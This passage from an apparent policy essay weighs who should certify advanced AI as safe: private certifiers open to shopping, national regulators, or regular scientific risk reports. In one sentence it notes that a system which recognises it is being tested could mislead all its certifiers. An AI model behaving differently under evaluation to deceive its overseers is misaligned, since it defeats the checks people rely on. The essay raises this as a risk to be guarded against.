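A rule that let the developer choose its certifier would instead make it easier for a dangerous system to pass. If three independent certifiers would each pass such a system 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one would pass it is 27 per cent, and the developer could look for that one. Congress should keep this in mind if it relies on private verification organisations. Requiring all three to agree, however, would hold back many safe systems. If each would clear a safe system 70 per cent of the time, all three would clear it only about a third of the time. A system that recognises it is being tested could also mislead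 all three at once.

National regulators, backed by courts and police, can demand documents, fine companies and close a data centre. Governments already do similar work in other industries. American officials crash cars into walls and publish the results, as ABC News notes in its account of CAISSI. Voters can also remove a government that gets it wrong. But a regulator can't inspect a foreign laboratory, and its government may be lenient with a company that brings in tax revenue or helps the army.

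The last position is that nobody should certify the end of the danger. Scientists would instead report regularly on the risk, as they do in the *International AI Safety Report*. This would prevent a false all-clear and leave companies no single announcement to lobby for. Regular reports also suit a danger that changes with each new model. But once a ban or pause is in force, somebody has to decide whether to lift it. If the reports don't lead to a decision, the companies or politicians who want the restriction gone may make it themselves.

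The best certifier depends on what people want to know. A national regulator with staff inside the companies could judge whether a particular model was safe to release and whether a developer was managing its risks, and a second institute could check its work. Neither the United States nor China would trust the other's word that it had no secret project, so verifying this would require inspectors whom both accept. Regular reports are the only sensible option at present for addressing the claim that the dangerous period has passed. AISI has just told its own prime minister that nobody has a reliable way to make the next, more capable systems safe, and a certifier with better legal powers would face the same problem.
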